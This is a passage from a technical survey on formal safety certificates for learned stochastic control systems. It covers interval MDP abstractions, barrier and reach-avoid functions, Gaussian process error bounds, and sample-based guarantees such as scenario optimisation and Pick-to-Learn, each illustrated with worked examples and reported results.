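It requires neither sorting nor linear programming. They prove that, for the same division of the state space and the noise, it never gives a lower certificate than intervals do, even when the intervals are supplemented with limits on the combined probability of groups of cells. The recursion of Wicker and colleagues has the same structure, with boxes of weights in place of the parts of the noise.

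The table compares the certified probabilities from the two kinds of model, averaged over 100 random starting cells.

| System | States | Intervals | Set-valued | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 901 | 0.645 | 0.923 | above 0.99 |
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.957 | 0.984 | above 0.99 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.479 | 0.707 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Heating, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.00 |

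The advantage is largest when the cells are coarse or the system has more variables. A finer grid also tightens the intervals, as the first two rows show, but takes more computation. For the two-variable unicycle with 5,626 states, computing the policy and its bounds took 4.5 minutes with the set-valued model and 17 with intervals, but for the three-variable unicycle it took 24 minutes with the set-valued model and 7 with intervals.

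Gracia and Lahijanian assume that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known. A GP model could probably replace the known dynamics if one widened each set of possible next states by the error bound, though they did not test this.

### Storing fewer intervals

An IMDP with m intervals along each of n state variables may have to store probability limits for mⁿ next cells for every cell and action. *Scalable Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems via Structural IMDP Abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) reduces this number by using the structure of the transition probabilities. If the noise acts independently on each variable, the probability of reaching a cell from a given state is a product with one factor per variable, and the model stores limits only for the factors. Four variables with ten intervals each then need 40 pairs of limits per cell and action instead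 of 10,000. The product form also excludes some of the impossible distributions that ordinary intervals allow.

The grid still has mⁿ cells. In their 2023 survey, Badings and colleagues describe a plan to avoid this by replacing the cells with nested rings around the goal, derived from a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the system is from the goal. The number of rings would not depend on the number of state variables. This was work in progress at the time, and the earlier method it builds on applies only to linear systems without noise.

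### What more data can achieve

Ideally, the certified probability approaches the best that any policy can achieve as the amount of data grows. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, study when this happens for a method that assumes no particular form for the dynamics or the noise. They replace each observed transition with a small Gaussian bump and combine the bumps to estimate the probability density of the next state, given the current state and action. Integrating this estimate over a cell gives a transition probability. The true density has to be smooth, but the noise may have very heavy tails.

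The error in the estimated transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(3 + d))

where n is now the number of observed transitions and d the number of state variables. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data for two variables, 128 times as much for four and about 33,000 times as much for twelve.

Zhang and Soudjani then prove that the probabilities computed on the estimated IMDP converge to those of the IMDP built from the true dynamics on the same grid. They bound the difference by the error of a single transition probability times the number of steps times the number of cells. For a grid the size of the puck's policy table and 50 steps, the product of steps and cells is about 1.5 million. The bound suffices to prove convergence, but it would be a poor guide to how much data a real application needs.

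The grid introduces an error that more data cannot remove. This error depends on the size of the cells and on how quickly the transition density changes with the current state. Zhang and Soudjani also estimate this rate of change from the data, and use it to choose cells small enough for a given tolerance. With more data, the result then converges to within that tolerance of the true optimum for the continuous system. Reaching the optimum itself would require ever smaller cells as well as ever more data.

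This is weaker than the results of Badings and Nazeri and their colleagues, whose intervals are valid, with the stated confidence, for the number of samples actually used. The intervals of Zhang and Soudjani cover the different starting points in a cell but include no margin for estimation error, and their error bounds leave out terms that vanish only as the data set grows. The lower bound computed from any particular data set may therefore be higher than the true probability.

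## Barrier functions that hold for every plausible model

The recursions so far compute a value for every cell at every step. A *barrier function* replaces all of these values with one function B of the state, which is low where runs start and high where they fail. If B rises only slowly on average, few runs can get from the low values to the high ones. B has to meet four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
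- B(x) ≤ a for every initial state x
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
- E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x

A run from any initial state then stays safe for N steps with probability at least

1 − (a + cN)

To prove this, we stop each run as soon as it enters an unsafe state. The expected value of B rises by at most c per step while a run continues, and B stays constant after the run stops. The expected value of B after N steps is therefore at most a + cN. Since B is at least 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in all others, the probability of failure is at most this expected value, and so at most a + cN.

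With a = 0.02, c = 0.001 and N = 50, the failure probability is at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, so the certified probability is 0.93. Over 1,000 steps, a + cN exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. If c = 0, the certified probability is 1 − a for any horizon.

### A barrier worked out by hand

Take the system x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), where the noise w is Gaussian with variance 0.01. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5, states with |x| ≥ 0.9 are unsafe, and the horizon is 15 steps. The simplest candidate is B(x) = (x/0.9)², which equals 1 at the edge of the unsafe region. The expected value of x² after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so x² grows by at most 0.01 on average, and B by at most 0.01/0.81. Higher powers give better bounds:

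| B(x) | a | c | Bound over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x/0.9)² | 0.309 | 0.0123 | 0.51 |
| (x/0.9)⁴ | 0.095 | 0.00055 | 0.90 |
| (x/0.9)⁶ | 0.029 | 0.000064 | 0.97 |

The actual failure probability is below one in a billion, so even the best of these bounds is very loose. The bounds depend more on the choice of barrier function than on how dangerous the system is.

For harder problems, a computer searches for B within a *template*, such as all polynomials up to some degree. In *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) give an example in which runs start between 2 and 2.3, the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9, and the state roughly halves at each step. A run almost certainly jumps over the unsafe interval, because its next state is on average at least nine standard deviations below the interval.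 But B has to be low at 2, high at 1.9 and low again near 1, which is difficult for a smooth polynomial. With c = 0, the best certified probability of safety was 0.006 for degree 3, 0.108 for degree 6 and 0.389 for degree 10. Oumer and colleagues propose using several simple functions together instead of one complicated one.

Their guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes that any run about to leave the modelled region stops at its last state inside. Leaving the region therefore doesn't count as a failure unless the user marks the region's edge as unsafe.

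### What changes when the model is uncertain

The first three conditions do not mention the dynamics. Epistemic uncertainty affects only the fourth, which now has to hold for every model f in a set of plausible ones:

E[B(f(x) + noise)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe x and every f in the set

Suppose the factor 0.5 in the example is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.7. For the fourth-power barrier, 0.7 is the worst case at every state, and the bound falls only from 0.897 to 0.891. If the range extended to 1.1, c would rise to about 0.55 and the bound would be useless after two steps. Such a low bound would be justified over 15 steps, because with a factor of 1.1 a run that starts at 0.5 drifts into the unsafe region in about seven steps.

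Like the worst-case bounds for IMDPs, this bound holds whether the unknown part stays fixed or is redrawn at each step, because the condition covers one step at a time. If the set contains the true dynamics with confidence 1 − δ, the certificate holds with the same confidence.

One could instead average the expected growth of the barrier function B over the posterior. This requirement is weaker, but the bound would then cover only a process that redraws the model at every step. A third option is to draw many models from the posterior and look for a single B that works for all of them. The resulting guarantee covers a share of the models in the posterior.

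### Tighter error bounds for Gaussian processes

For a GP, the plausible models are all functions within an error bound around the posterior mean. In *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) tighten this bound for noise that never exceeds a known limit ν. They argue that such noise is realistic because physical systems cannot jump an infinite distance in one step.

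Since the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, with weights wᵢ(x), its error has two parts: the error it would have with noise-free data and the weighted sum of the noise. Reed and colleagues bound them separately:

error at x ≤ s(x)·√(R² − r) + noise term

Here s(x) is the posterior standard deviation, R is the assumed limit on the norm of f (called B in the previous section), and r is, roughly, the part of R² that the observations already explain. The noise term has two versions:

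certain: ν · Σ |wᵢ(x)|

with confidence 1 − δ: ν · √( 2 ln(2/δ) · Σ wᵢ(x)² )

The first version assumes that all the noise values could shift the prediction in the same direction. The second uses Hoeffding's inequality to account for independent noise values partly cancelling. With 100 observations of weight 0.01 each, the first gives ν and the second gives 0.27ν at 95 per cent confidence.

On a car model with three state variables, the average error bound was 13.7 with a standard GP bound and about 1.1 with the new one. Reed and colleagues also passed the inputs through a trained neural network before applying the kernel, a technique called *deep kernel learning*. This reduced the new bound to about 0.11, compared with an actual average error of 0.03. They argue that it is reasonable to expect the old norm limit R to hold for the new kernel, but they do not prove it.

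They build a barrier by dividing the safe set into regions and requiring the growth condition to hold in each region for every next state the error bound allows. They tested this on a pendulum balanced upright by a learned controller. The table shows the effect of the error bound on c and on the certified probability.

| Error bound | c | Over 1 step | Over 10 steps | Time to find B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
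| Older, certain | 0.499 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 minutes |
| New, certain | 0.077 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 2.5 minutes |
| New, 95% confidence | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.3 minutes |

Because c is multiplied by the number of steps, a moderately tighter error bound can determine whether any guarantee remains after ten steps.

The result in the last row needs a further argument to support its stated 95 per cent confidence. Reed and colleagues prove their probabilistic bound for one state at a time, whereas a barrier uses it at all states simultaneously. They take the largest error bound in each region, but this doesn't ensure that the bound holds at every state in the region at once. Bounds that hold with certainty don't have this problem. The correction for the probabilistic bound might be modest. Requiring it to hold at 10,000 states simultaneously would widen the noise term by a factor of about 1.9, though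 one would still have to cover the states in between.

### Posterior samples when part of the state is hidden

Sensors often measure only part of the state. A camera, for example, records the puck's position at each step but not its velocity. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues, 2025) finds barriers for such systems. It assumes that the dynamics are a polynomial with unknown coefficients θ, and that noise affects the measurements but not the motion.

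They first draw samples of θ from the posterior with a *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, which repeats the following steps:

1. Propose new values for θ and the initial state, close to the last accepted ones.
2. Simulate the system from this initial state. Without noise in the motion, the proposed values determine the whole hidden trajectory.
3. Compute how probable the actual measurements would be given this trajectory.
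4. Accept the proposal with a probability that depends on how well it explains the data compared with the last accepted values, and on the prior.

Successive samples resemble each other, so Lefringhausen and colleagues discard 150 for every one they keep.

Their barrier h has the opposite sign convention. It is positive inside a set of states and zero on the set's edge, and it has to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), with γ between 0 and 1

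A state with h ≥ 0 can then only lead to another state with h ≥ 0, so the system never leaves the set. This inequality can be checked at infinitely many states because all its terms are polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, as with x² − 2x + 3 = (x − 1)² + 2. *Sum-of-squares optimisation* searches for coefficients of h that make the difference between the two sides of the inequality a sum of squares. This search is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

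The experiment used a neuron model with two state variables and three unknown parameters. The data were 2,000 noisy measurements of one of the state variables. Lefringhausen and colleagues searched for a single h that satisfied the inequality for 696 posterior samples, then tested it on 232 new ones. If h passes on all 232, a counting argument gives 99.9 per cent confidence that, with probability at least 0.95, the true system stays in the set once inside it.

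They repeated the procedure on 50 new data sets. The search found a candidate every time. Of these, 36 passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the true system. When they sampled models from the prior instead of the posterior, the search failed all 50 times because the models differed too much for one function to fit them all.

The 0.95 is a share of the posterior, so the guarantee depends on the prior and on the samples being independent. For the models the guarantee covers, the system stays safe forever, which is possible only because the motion has no noise. Lefringhausen and colleagues suggest drawing new samples and trying again if a candidate fails. Each attempt is another chance for a candidate to pass by luck, so after ten attempts the confidence would fall from 99.9 to 99 per cent.

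### Uncertain policies are easier than uncertain dynamics

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues consider a system with known dynamics and a BNN policy that draws new weights from its posterior at every step. A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to almost any weights, including ones that steer into an obstacle. Even if only one draw in a thousand were dangerous, a run of 10,000 steps would almost certainly include a dangerous one.

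Lechner and colleagues therefore look for a set of weights from which any sequence of draws keeps the system safe. They train a second, ordinary neural network as the certificate. Like h above, it marks out a region that contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, and the proof has to show that no weights in the set can take the system out of this region. During operation, the policy rejects any weights drawn from outside the set and draws again, so the system stays safe for an unlimited time. They also use the method during reinforcement learning, so that the policy avoids unsafe runs while training.

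Rejecting unsafe samples works for a policy because the designer decides which weights it uses. Rejecting samples of uncertain dynamics would prove nothing about the real system. If the puck slides out of control whenever friction is below 0.6, deleting those values from the posterior does not change the table's friction. The posterior probability outside the safe set therefore has to count as a possible failure.

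### Reaching the goal

A barrier proves only that the system stays safe, and a puck that never moves is safe. In 2023 Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, introduced a function V that also proves that the system reaches its goal. For a required probability p,

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state
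- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state
- outside the goal, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V falls by at least ε > 0 in one step

For p = 0.9, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before a run can fail. Since V is non-negative and falls on average, the probability that it ever rises to 10 is at most 1/10. V cannot keep falling by ε forever without becoming negative, so in every run, either the system eventually reaches the goal or V reaches 10. The run therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.9.

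The theorem gives no time limit, but we can derive one from ε. A run takes at most 1/ε steps on average to reach either the goal or the high value. With ε = 0.1, the average is at most 10 steps, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a run has reached neither after 200 steps is at most 0.05. The puck would then reach the goal safely within 200 steps with probability at least 0.85.

Žikelić and colleagues train V and the policy together as neural networks, and a verifier checks the conditions. They treat the dynamics and the noise distribution as known, so the guarantee accounts for aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. In principle, one could require V to decrease in expectation under every model in a plausible set, as with B.

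### Barriers directly from observed transitions

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) presents a software tool that needs only a set of observed transitions. The growth condition depends on the dynamics only through the expected value of B at the next state. LUCID estimates this expectation directly as a weighted sum of the values of B at the observed next states, with weights that come from a kernel, as in the mean of a GP. B is a sum of sine and cosine waves, which turns the search for B into a linear programme with constraints at the points of a regular lattice.

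LUCID handles epistemic uncertainty in the estimate with an adjustable *robustness radius*. A larger radius protects against larger errors in the estimate but makes the growth condition stricter. With a large enough radius, the certificate holds for the true system.

Casablanca and colleagues state that, for Barr₂ and Barr₃, two benchmarks with two state variables, their published experiments certify safety only with respect to the distribution estimated from 1,000 transitions. These certificates therefore do not account for epistemic uncertainty.

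| System | State variables | Steps | Certified probability | Lattice points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 15 | 0.931 | 300 | 1 second |
| Barr₂ | 2 | 5 | 0.632 | 108,900 | 5 minutes |
| Barr₃ | 2 | 5 | 0.516 | 108,900 | 3 minutes |
| Overtaking car | 3 | 5 | 0.537 | 343,000 | 94 minutes |

Simulation from selected initial states gave safety probabilities of about 0.95 to 1. The linear system is the one worked out by hand above, where the sixth-power barrier gives 0.97 if the dynamics are known.

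### When only the noise distribution is unknown

Two papers from 2026 consider systems with known dynamics but an unknown noise distribution. The user has independent noise samples, for example from past measurements of gusts. The uncertainty about the distribution is epistemic.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, study a limited horizon. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence and allows a stated error. In their first method, a polynomial h has to satisfy a condition like that of Lefringhausen and colleagues for every sampled noise value. If h has m coefficients and the number of samples is at least

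(2/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + m )

then with confidence 1 − δ, the system stays in the set where h > 0 for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 4,382 samples. For a system of this size, Wu and colleagues certified five steps with probability 0.951. The certified set covered 65 per cent of the safe region, compared with 45 per cent for a barrier that had to allow for every possible noise value.

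This first method treats the rarest sampled gust like the most common one. For a model of a jet engine with strong noise, it found no certified set, even with ε = 0.99. The second method uses the expected growth of B, estimated as the sample average plus a safety margin. It worked for the jet engine, but its guarantee covers only one step because, as with the GP bounds of Reed and colleagues, the stated confidence applies to one state at a time, not to all the states of a longer run.

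*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) starts from a theorem about safety over an unlimited horizon. Suppose the noise lies in a known bounded set and every part of that set has positive probability. Then the system has a chance of staying safe forever from some state only if the safe region contains a *robust invariant set*, which no sequence of noise values can make the system leave. Without such a set, from every state, some noise sequence leads to failure, and over unlimited time one of these sequences will eventually occur.

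The method first computes a robust invariant set from the known range of the noise, then uses noise samples to certify that the system reaches this set within K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Once the system reaches the set, it stays safe forever, so the bound no longer falls with time. In one example with ε = 0.03, the robust invariant set covered 10 per cent of the safe region and the certified set covered 87 per cent. One state outside the invariant set had a certified probability of 0.94 of staying safe for all time. For the same state, the finite-time method gives 0.97ᴺ over N steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

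Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with up to six state variables. On the six-dimensional system, the robust invariant set covered 6.5 per cent of the safe region, the set with a certified probability of at least 0.8 covered 19 per cent, and the set with at least 0.5 covered 73 per cent.

Neither paper covers learned dynamics, and the finite-time paper lists unknown dynamics as future work. The theorem for unlimited time also excludes Gaussian noise, which would eventually push a puck off any table.

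### Barriers compared with cells

A barrier can give a looser bound than a recursion because it applies the worst growth anywhere in the safe set to every step. If B can grow by 0.01 in one corner of the table, c is 0.01 for every run, including those that never go near that corner. A recursion lowers the values only of cells from which the puck might reach the corner. However, the expectation in the growth condition includes noise of any size, so a barrier avoids the loss that Wicker and colleagues' cut-off causes at every step.

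The advantage of barriers over grids in high dimensions depends on the form of the model. A polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients for four state variables and 1,820 for twelve, far fewer than the number of cells in a grid. But sum-of-squares optimisation requires polynomial dynamics, and most learned models are not polynomials. Barrier methods for GPs and neural networks therefore often still need some form of grid. Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into regions, and LUCID uses a lattice that would need 24 million points for four variables at the density used for the car.

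Robust value iteration on an IMDP gives lower and upper bounds on the reach-avoid probability for every cell, and the policy that maximises the lower bound, whereas a standard barrier covers only safety for a given policy. If the search for a barrier fails, the policy may be unsafe, the set of plausible models may be too large, or the template may be too small, as in the example of Oumer and colleagues.

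## Certificates from a finite number of sampled models

One can draw a finite number of complete models from the posterior, run the policy on each and count the failures. Recursions and barriers, by contrast, have to bound the behaviour of infinitely many plausible models at once. Drawing a model from a BNN means drawing one weight vector and using it for every step of a run. For a GP, it means drawing a whole function, and the sampling method of Hewing and colleagues gives the matching trajectory. Because each model stays fixed for a full run, persistent errors build up as they would on a real table.

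### The counting bound

Suppose a designer settles on a policy and then draws N independent models. If the policy fails on a share ε of the posterior, it passes on all N models with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For any ε above 1 − β^(1/N), this probability is below β. So if the policy does pass on all of them, then with confidence 1 − β,

share of models on which the policy fails ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

With N = 1,000 and β equal to one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 per cent. With β = 0.01, it is 0.46 per cent. For the same bound, the higher confidence therefore takes only three times as many samples, even though β is 10,000 times smaller. Halving the bound at a fixed β takes about twice as many. The bound does not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the horizon, although these affect how long each run takes.

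A few failures do not ruin the result. If the policy fails on k of the N models, the bound is the ε that solves

Σ (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, with i running from 0 to k

For 5 failures in 1,000 and the same β, it is about 2.5 per cent.

Without noise, a single run from a given start shows whether the policy passes on a model. With noise, we can count a model as passing if the policy succeeds in it with probability at least 0.9, say, and the number of passing models then gives a share-of-models guarantee. But this requires computing or estimating that probability for every sampled model. It is simpler to draw a fresh noise sequence along with each model and count single runs. A thousand successes then show that a run succeeds with probability at least 98.6 per cent on average over the posterior. This is a posterior-average guarantee with the unknown part held fixed, and like any simulation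 result, it covers only the starting states used in the runs.

The 1.4 per cent is a share of the posterior. Applying it to the real puck requires assuming that the real system is another draw from the same distribution. If almost all the posterior probability is on friction between 0.9 and 1.1 but the true value is 0.5, we learn nothing about the real puck from a thousand passes.

### Getting one sample close to the truth

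Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, drop this assumption. They treat the unknown part of the dynamics as a fixed function whose norm is at most a known number B, as in the GP error bounds used for IMDPs. They then draw enough functions from the GP posterior that, with confidence 1 − δ, at least one of them is within ε of the true function at every input. The number required is

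N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^(−(C + φ)))

A single sampled function comes that close with probability at least e^(−(C + φ)), where C and φ represent different obstacles.

φ depends on the tolerance ε. It is defined so that e^(−φ) is the probability that a function drawn from the GP before any data stays within ε of zero everywhere. Data only narrow the distribution, so a function drawn from the posterior stays within ε of the posterior mean with at least this probability. A small ε makes this unlikely and φ large.

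C accounts for the difference between the true function and the posterior mean. It bounds half the squared distance between them, in a norm that also penalises differences at the observed inputs. The probability that a sample hits the true function is at least e^(−C) times the probability that it hits the mean. One can compute C from the data, B and the noise level, and the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the chance that every sample misses.

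For δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 440 samples if C + φ is 5, about 66,000 if it is 10, and almost ten million if it is 15. When several components of the state have unknown dynamics, their exponents add. A puck with four unknown components and an exponent of 5 for each would require about 1.5 billion samples. If the designer uses the known relation between position and velocity, only the two velocity equations remain unknown, and about 66,000 samples are enough.

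The number of samples also depends strongly on the tolerance ε. Prajapat and colleagues show that, for the usual kernel, φ grows at most like a power of log(1/ε), with a higher power for more inputs. For *Matérn* kernels, whose functions are rougher, φ can grow like a power of 1/ε. If that power is 1, halving ε doubles φ and so roughly squares the factor e^φ in the number of samples.

### A tube around each sample

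Nobody knows which sampled function is the close one, so the method protects against all of them. For a given sequence of actions, it simulates every sample without noise and puts a ball around each predicted state. If the unknown function acts directly on the state, the radius after k steps is

(ε + w̄) · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

where w̄ is the largest possible noise and L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. The balls around one sample's trajectory form a tube. With confidence 1 − δ, the real trajectory stays inside at least one of these tubes, so actions that keep every tube in the safe region also keep the real system there.

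With ε + w̄ = 0.01, the radius after 50 steps is 0.5 if L = 1 and more than 11 if L = 1.1. If L = 0.96, it never exceeds 0.25. The method is useful mainly when feedback can bring L close to 1 or below. Its advantage over an ordinary worst-case prediction is that it treats only the small remainder ε as a new error at every step. The differences between samples represent the rest of the model uncertainty, and each sample keeps its own dynamics throughout.

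Prajapat and colleagues use *model predictive control*. The controller plans a short sequence of actions that is safe for every sampled system, applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Each plan must end in a region where a known action keeps all the sampled systems safe.

The controller also uses new measurements to rule out samples. After each step, it compares a sample's earlier prediction with the sample's new prediction from the measured state, using the same planned actions. For a sample within ε of the truth, the two predictions can differ only by a margin computable in advance. The controller discards any sample that exceeds this margin, so the one close to the truth always remains. Discarding samples makes later plans less cautious. It is also necessary for the proof, because it ensures that the remaining predictions have changed so little that the rest of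 the old plan, followed by the known safe action, is still safe for all of them. So if a safe plan exists at the start, then with confidence 1 − δ one exists at every later step, and the system stays safe indefinitely.

In one experiment, a car swerves into another lane over 51 steps of 60 milliseconds. The GP learned how the heading and steering angles affect the car's motion from 45 noise-free observations. With δ = 0.01, Prajapat and colleagues computed the tubes for 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. More samples gave narrower tubes, and with enough of them the tubes fitted inside the track, although ε fell only slowly once N was large. An older method that treats the whole model error as new at each step produced regions that grew exponentially. These were extremely conservative after 14 steps and then became too large to compute. The steering commands came from an optimisation that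 used the car's true dynamics, so the experiment tests prediction rather than planning.

In the other experiment, which does test planning, the controller had to bring a pendulum upright without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity. For ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, 70 samples were enough, so each sample had roughly a one in ten chance of being close to the truth. The controller brought the pendulum upright and met all constraints. Each round of planning took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, seven times as long as the 15-millisecond time step, so this controller could not yet run a real pendulum at that rate.

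In both experiments, Prajapat and colleagues estimated φ by counting how many samples fell within ε of the mean, so the numbers of samples depend on this estimate as well as on the theorem.

### Environments known only through sampled runs

Sometimes the distribution over models describes real variation instead of ignorance. For example, a drone meets different winds on different days, drawn from an unknown distribution. The exact transition probabilities on a given day are also unknown and can only be estimated from flights. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives a guarantee that covers both layers of uncertainty.

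The method divides the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set, and uses the training set only to find a policy. For each environment in the verification set, it builds an IMDP from the observed runs and computes the policy's worst-case success probability in that IMDP. With confidence 1 − γ, this is a lower bound on the policy's success probability in that environment. The certified performance is the lowest of these bounds. The *risk* is the probability that the policy does worse than the certified performance in a new environment.

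The counting bound would apply directly if every lower bound were certain. But with 300 verification environments and γ = 0.0001, the guaranteed probability that all 300 lower bounds hold is only 0.97, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow a few of the lower bounds to be wrong and count the policy as having failed in those environments. This limits the risk to 2.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for fully known environments.

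On the drone problem, the policy's success probability was at least 0.711 in every sampled environment, and the method certified 0.710 without access to the true models. The success probability fell below 0.710 in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments. A new environment meets the 0.710 bound with probability at least 0.973, so a single flight in new weather succeeds with probability at least 0.973 × 0.710, or about 0.69.

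One unusually windy day can determine the lowest bound. The method therefore lets the user discard the k worst environments, which raises the certified performance and also the risk. For the drone, the figures are:

| Environments discarded | Limit on the risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The theorem holds for each k separately. Someone who picks the most attractive result after seeing all three has to add up the three error probabilities, which lowers the confidence from 99 to 97 per cent.

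The certified 0.710 is so close to the true 0.711 because Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million simulated runs per environment. That many runs would be impossible with a real drone, since 300 verification environments would mean 300 days of different weather, with up to a million flights on each. Runs in models drawn from a posterior need only computation. Estimating the success probability in each sampled model by simulation involves the same two layers of sampling, first models and then runs, and the theorem covers this case too because it works with any lower bound that has a stated confidence.

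### Why tuned policies need a different count

Schnitzer and colleagues keep the training and verification sets apart because the counting bound does not hold for a policy tuned on the same samples. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each of which independently fails on 5 per cent of models. Each has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of passing on all 100 sampled models, so about six of the 1,000 will pass by luck. A search will almost certainly find one of these. With β = 0.01, the counting bound then gives a maximum failure rate of 4.5 per cent for that policy, although its true rate, like that of every other candidate, is 5 per cent.

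If the list of candidates is finite, one can divide β by its length. In this example, doing so raises the bound to 10.9 per cent and makes it valid for whichever policy the search selects. A neural network has infinitely many possible weights, so this correction does not apply to it directly.

Prajapat and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their theorem concerns only the distance between the sampled models and the true one, so it holds for every sequence of actions at once. The controller can therefore plan on the same samples that support the guarantee.

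*Scenario optimisation* uses the fact that a tuned policy often depends on only a few of the samples. The designer looks for the policy whose lowest success probability across the sampled models, or *scenarios*, is highest. A sample is a *support sample* if removing it would change the resulting policy. When there are few support samples, the others serve almost as a fresh test, so the limit on the risk depends on the number of support samples.

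Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, apply this to 200 sampled models whose transition probabilities are fully known. At each step, they improve the policy on the model where it currently does worst. The support samples are the models on which the final policy has its lowest success probability. For a drone in uniformly distributed wind, the policy had a success probability of at least 0.195 on all 200 samples. The limit on the risk was 24.5 per cent, and the observed risk was 7.7 per cent.

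Merging the 200 models into one IMDP gave a success probability of only 0.065 and no useful bound on the risk. The merged model drops the dependencies between states, so, as Rickard and colleagues point out, the wind can push the drone both left and right during one flight.

Using all the samples both to tune the policy and to certify it isn't always better than splitting them. If Rickard and colleagues had tuned the policy on 100 models and tested it on the other 100, the limit on the risk would have been 10.9 per cent at the same confidence. The policy would probably have been somewhat worse, and the certified performance would have been the policy's lowest success probability on the test models. Their guarantee also assumes that the algorithm finds the unique best policy and that it would find the same policy from the support samples alone. They show convergence only in experiments.

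### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a procedure that works with any training algorithm, even one that does not find an optimum:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set T.
2. Test the policy on all samples outside T.
3. If it passes on all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the sample with the worst failure to T, retrain the policy on T and return to step 2.

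The final policy depends only on the samples in T, and it passes when tested on all the others. Those other samples influenced which ones went into T, so they are not quite a fresh test set. The bound corrects for this by accounting for the many sets of the same size as T that the procedure could have selected. For 1,000 samples and β of one in a million, the limit on the risk is about 2.9 per cent if T contains 5 samples and 9.8 per cent if it contains 50. For a policy fixed in advance, the limit would be 1.4 per cent.

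Paccagnan and colleagues tested the procedure on a drone with six state variables that has 64 steps to reach a goal in turbulence. Each sample is a complete sequence of gusts. They used an IMDP to find the policy, but its intervals did not have to contain the true probabilities, because the certificate comes from the samples. With 50 sequences, the average certified success probability was above 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for an IMDP whose intervals did have to contain them. The policy itself was also better when data were scarce. The certificate remains valid even if the gusts are correlated over time, which would invalidate the ordinary IMDP. However, it covers only the starting state used in the test, whereas an IMDP gives a bound for every cell.

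Three further experiments compared the procedure with other ways of using data:

- For an oscillator with an uncertain initial state, the task was to find a small region that contains the final state with high probability. From 2,000 samples, Pick-to-Learn certified a risk of 3.4 per cent on average. Its typical region had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for two methods that set data aside for testing or calibration.
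- For a simple linear system and 128 samples, it limited the probability of an excessive cost to 0.294 on average. The alternative was a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which charges a penalty for moving away from a distribution over policies chosen before seeing the data. It gave 0.353. The actual probabilities were 0.164 and 0.179.
- In the last experiment, each of 10,000 samples was a complete linear system with different parameters. A classical method proves stability with a single Lyapunov function for all the systems, and it failed once the parameters varied too much. Pick-to-Learn still found controllers that kept the effect of disturbances small.

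The last experiment comes closest to certifying a policy on models sampled from a posterior. Paccagnan and colleagues drew the parameters from a chosen distribution, but the theorem requires only independent samples, so models sampled from a BNN or GP posterior would also qualify. The guarantee would then be relative to that posterior, as it is with the simple count.

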